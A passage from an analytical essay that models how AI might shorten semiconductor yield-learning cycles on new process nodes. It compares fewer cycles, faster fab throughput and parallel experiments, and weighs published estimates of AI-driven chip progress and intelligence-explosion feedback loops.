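A fab would have to cut its factory time by two-thirds, from 90 days to 30, to save as much time as it would by halving the number of cycles. The comparison is the same for a node that needs ten cycles, but it changes with the analysis time. If analysis took 10 days per cycle instead of 30, halving the factory time would save 45% of the total instead of 37.5%, close to the 50% saved by halving the number of cycles.

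The three changes differ in difficulty. Analysis can't be instant, because electrical tests and new masks take time. Cutting it to five days would bring the total to 570 days. Halving the factory time to 45 days is realistic for a few lots, since a hot lot, which goes to the front of every queue, takes about 35 to 76 days.

Halving the number of cycles is much more demanding. On TSMC's curves, each cycle cut defect density (D0) by 25% to 30%, and reaching the same result in half as many cycles would require cuts of 44% to 51% per cycle. Better diagnosis alone wouldn't be enough, since in the earlier example of six successive fixes, even perfect diagnosis would only reduce the average from 8.6 cycles to six. To go lower, engineers would have to make some of the six decisions without waiting for finished wafers.

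### The limits of each route

Six cycles could take 35 days each only if the fab held machines idle for every experimental lot, the laboratory finished its work within days, and no fix had to wait for a new mask. Two cycles of 95 days would be enough only if AI could settle nearly everything through simulation, short loops and existing records. The first cycle would expose the faults nobody had predicted, and the second would confirm the fixes. The fixes would all have to work together the first time, which Intel's didn't on its 14 nm process.

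The totals of 210 and 190 days are too close to show which route is faster. Six fast cycles would take 174 days if a lot could get through the fab in 24 days. The route that learns more per cycle would take 285 days if engineers needed three cycles instead of two.

Combining fewer cycles with faster cycles cuts the total to 70 days, about a tenth of the starting case. But each change saves fewer days once the other has been made. Going from six cycles to two saves 480 days when a cycle takes 120 days, but only 140 when it takes 35. AI that reduces the number of cycles would therefore save the most time in a fab with slow cycles.

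Running cycles faster can also reduce how much engineers learn from each one. In the simulation Ishimaru presented for Rapidus, part of the speedup came from cutting lots from 25 wafers to 13. A split lot of 13 would have about six wafers per setting. With the noise assumed in the earlier split-lot example, the smallest yield difference engineers could reliably detect would rise from 11 points to 16, so they might need two small lots to learn as much as they would from one large lot.

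On the other hand, quick results reach engineers before the machines have changed much and while the problem is still fresh in their minds. Hutcheson stresses the second effect and calls the gains from faster learning cycles exponential. In the model, the time saved is only proportional to the days cut from each cycle. But if each cycle reduces D0 by a constant percentage, the factor by which D0 has fallen by a fixed date grows exponentially with the number of cycles completed. At 0.45 halvings per cycle, D0 falls 6.5-fold in 720 days with 120-day cycles and 20-fold with 75-day cycles.

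### The case for learning more

Processing alone takes 24 to 40 days for a conventional lot, which limits how much a fab can shorten each cycle. Giving some lots priority also delays the others. Better analysis needs little new equipment, since much of it uses records from wafers the fab has already made.

Speeding up a whole fab requires a lot of equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* says that some single-wafer machines process fewer wafers than batch machines and are more complex and expensive. The article also warns that production cycle times could lengthen, which would happen if Rapidus bought too few machines and queues built up in front of them.

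AI can also help run a fab faster, but the measured gains are small. *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) trained a model to choose which groups of machines in a simulated fab to make more efficient. The model reduced average cycle time by 1.8% compared with a rule of thumb. Its performance peaked after 30 to 40 rounds of training and then declined. The researchers tested it at round 40, so the result is probably near the best it could do. In the worked case, cutting factory time by 1.8% would save 10 of the 720 days.

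*Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) cites estimates that cutting cycle time by 5% to 10% can save a fab tens of millions of dollars a year. That makes such cuts worthwhile for production, but for yield learning, even a 10% cut saves only 54 days over six cycles, less than half the time saved by avoiding one cycle.

### The case for running cycles faster

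The best argument for speed is that fabs have already achieved it, TSMC with night shifts and others with hot lots. Shorter cycles also help regardless of what is causing the failures, whereas a model that recognizes etching faults may be useless against a wiring fault. And when engineers misdiagnose a fault, they lose 35 days instead of 120. Six successive fixes, each with a 70% chance of success per cycle, take 300 days on average with 35-day cycles. With 120-day cycles, they take 800 days on average even if the chance of success is 90%.

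An engineer who develops AI models at a Samsung fab in the United States argues in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that some faults are impossible to infer before they occur. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 through an interaction that no model includes, and the fab's sensors may not record the signal that would reveal it. Other faults appear only when a fab runs about 1,000 wafers a day. AI can speed up the analysis of each run, but the engineer thinks it is extremely unlikely to make the runs unnecessary.

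Faults that appear only at volume are a weaker reason than the others to run cycles faster. Prioritizing a few lots does little to expose these faults, so engineers benefit only if the whole fab runs faster or produces more.

Rapidus may show how much faster cycles help. Futurum reports that it wants to bring a new product to commercial yield in three to six months, compared with about a year at other advanced fabs. If Rapidus can cut factory time from 120 days to 50, and analysis takes 20 days in both cases, each cycle would shrink from 140 days to 70, and the same number of cycles would take six months instead of a year. Rapidus would then need little or no extra learning per cycle to meet its target.

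But Rapidus also hopes to use AI to learn more from each wafer. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 150 of its engineers went to Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024 to learn IBM's 2 nm process. That head start should save some cycles. If Rapidus succeeds, outsiders will have trouble telling how much each of these contributed.

Most of the speed in these examples comes from longer working hours and different machines, not from AI. Unless AI finds much faster ways to process wafers, it will probably affect the time model mainly through N and A.

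### Running more experiments in parallel

A company can also save cycles by testing combinations of options together instead of settling one decision at a time. Suppose engineers have to make two decisions, each with four options, and the best choice for the second depends on the first. If they make one decision after the other, testing 12 wafers per option, they need two cycles and 96 wafers. If they test all 16 combinations together, with 12 wafers each, they need one cycle and 192 wafers.

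Futurum puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000. Customers pay this price, so a fab running at full capacity gives up roughly that much in sales for each experimental wafer. The extra 96 wafers would cost $1.9 million to $2.9 million, which is cheap for bringing a node forward by four months.

The cost of testing every combination grows very quickly with the number of decisions, though. Six decisions with four options each have 4,096 combinations. Testing them all would take about 49,000 wafers, worth $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or eight months' output of a fab that starts 6,000 wafers a month. Making the decisions one at a time would take 288 wafers. A factorial design could take far fewer than 49,000 wafers if most of the decisions didn't affect one another.

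AI could make this route cheaper by ruling out bad options in advance. If it reliably eliminated two of the four options for each decision, only 64 combinations would remain, and testing them would take 768 wafers, worth $15 million to $23 million. Saving cycles this way may be easier than having AI predict the best option every time, because the best option only has to be among those that engineers test. But engineers can't test a fix for a fault that nobody has seen yet.

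Extra lots also lengthen the queues at busy machines, so a fab that adds many experiments must make fewer wafers for sale, buy more machines or accept longer cycles.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, makes a more general version of this argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). He points out that the usual economic models of automated research let progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. In his example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it has, because they need several rounds of finding improvements, carrying them out and testing them.

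Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research a field can usefully do in parallel. Better tools raise this limit, and his examples include a simulator accurate enough for engineers to run tests side by side. He thinks the limit has usually mattered less than a shortage of researchers, but could matter much more once AI makes researchers plentiful. He also warns that copies of one AI model tend to share the same biases. In a fab, the copies might all trace a yield problem to the same wrong machine.

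### What writers on AI-driven growth assume about chips

Some researchers expect that once AI can do AI research, each generation will help build the next and progress will become extremely fast, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion. Better chips could contribute, so these researchers have to make assumptions about how fast chip technology can improve.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI could improve its own software, chip technology, or the number of chips produced. They estimate the delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new model. They expect it to take "many months" to bring new chip technology into fabs and make a stock of new chips, and years to build new fabs to increase chip production.

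Davidson and colleagues' chip technology loop covers both new designs and new manufacturing processes, which have very different delays. They say fabs can start printing a new design within weeks and would take about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. The estimate of weeks fits a mature node, since a mask takes about nine days to make, although the first finished wafers come out months later.

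"Many months" is harder to defend for a new node. Davidson and colleagues also put TSMC's research in the range of months, but the worked case takes two years from first silicon. Halving both the number of cycles and the factory time would reduce that to 225 days, or seven and a half months, not counting path-finding. Their estimate would therefore require large reductions in both cycle count and factory time. They expect AI to shorten the delays as it improves. They also expect software research to be automated before chip research, so the AI working on chips could be far more capable than today's.

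They also estimate that each doubling of research inputs has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. They see about a 65% chance that the chip technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The historical figure includes spending on physical experiments as well as researchers' work, and they acknowledge that it would be lower for researchers' work alone. It also doesn't show how soon results would arrive if the number of researchers suddenly grew a thousandfold, the gap Trammell identifies.

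*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later economic model that combines full automation of software research with only 5% automation elsewhere. In its simulation, growth becomes unlimited within six years. That is long enough for three nodes to mature one after another at 720 days each, so slow yield learning doesn't rule out that result. But if the model makes the assumption that Trammell criticizes, it may underestimate how long the hardware part would take.

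Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software because companies can use an improved AI system in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The time model supports this distinction, since even the 70-day limit, which requires extreme success on both routes, is slow compared with deploying new software. Tom Davidson also co-wrote the paper, so its view isn't entirely independent.

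The Samsung engineer is more sceptical about hardware. The engineer guesses that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, growth in the output of advanced chips would rise from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years. Much of the reasoning is about the supply of EUV machines and the time it takes to build fabs, so the guess is weak evidence of how fast a node could mature. The engineer says that accurate yield prediction without physical wafers would be a reason to reconsider. But AI wouldn't have to replace all the wafers, because replacing half the cycles would halve the time.

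Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, calculates how much AI might shorten chip projects by about 2031, using made-up inputs to show how the answer depends on each stage. In his middle scenario, a custom chip takes 32% less time, although manufacturing, which initially takes 20% of the project's time, becomes only 3% faster. If manufacturing became twice as fast instead, the saving would rise to 41%.

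Wang assumes that manufacturing time falls by 0% to 9%, depending on the scenario. That seems reasonable for ordinary production, but fabs can cut the time by much more for a few experimental lots. The assumption also matters more for yield learning, where the fab takes up three-quarters of the time in the worked case. Wang also reports that NVIDIA, TSMC and the software company Synopsys made some mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster. This can shorten A when a fix needs a new mask, but the wafers take just as long to get through the fab.

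In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (2026), Shibo Chen, an architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, is much more optimistic. He predicts that development times could fall to a third of today's, with many advanced chips taking six to nine months. He writes mainly about design and validation, where engineers can test many changes without making a wafer. His claim that test-chip turnaround is moving from months towards days can't apply to new wafers on a leading-edge node, since even Rapidus promises only 15 days for its fastest lots.

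### When an AI project would need a new node

Most AI projects can use a node that has already matured. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the main processors in leading AI accelerators in 2024 and 2025 used TSMC's N5 and N3 process families. N5 had reached a D0 of about 0.1 by 2020. Making more of these chips requires more factory capacity, packaging and memory, which faster yield learning on the next node won't provide. Epoch AI says high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks next to the processor, was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

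A better design can also compensate for an older node. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites an estimate that moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up transformers, the neural networks behind language models, by at most 2.9 times. It also reports that specialized 12 nm chips can outperform general-purpose 7 nm chips by 2.5 times when running AI models. Designers can try ideas faster on the older node because going from a finished design to a chip takes three to four months at 12 nm and six to nine months at 3 nm.

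The paper promotes automated chip design, so it may overstate the importance of design relative to manufacturing. It also compares specialized chips with general-purpose ones. Once competitors have equally specialized designs, the newer node's performance, up to 2.9 times higher, is a large advantage, and a project may need that node to keep up.

A project lasting a year or two would have to use a node that already exists or is close to production. A longer one could benefit from a node still in early development, but yield learning is only part of the wait for it. Halving the number of cycles in the worked case would save 360 days if the new fabs were ready early enough to benefit. That is 14% to 20% of the five to seven years that TSMC's C.C. Wei gave for a node such as A14.
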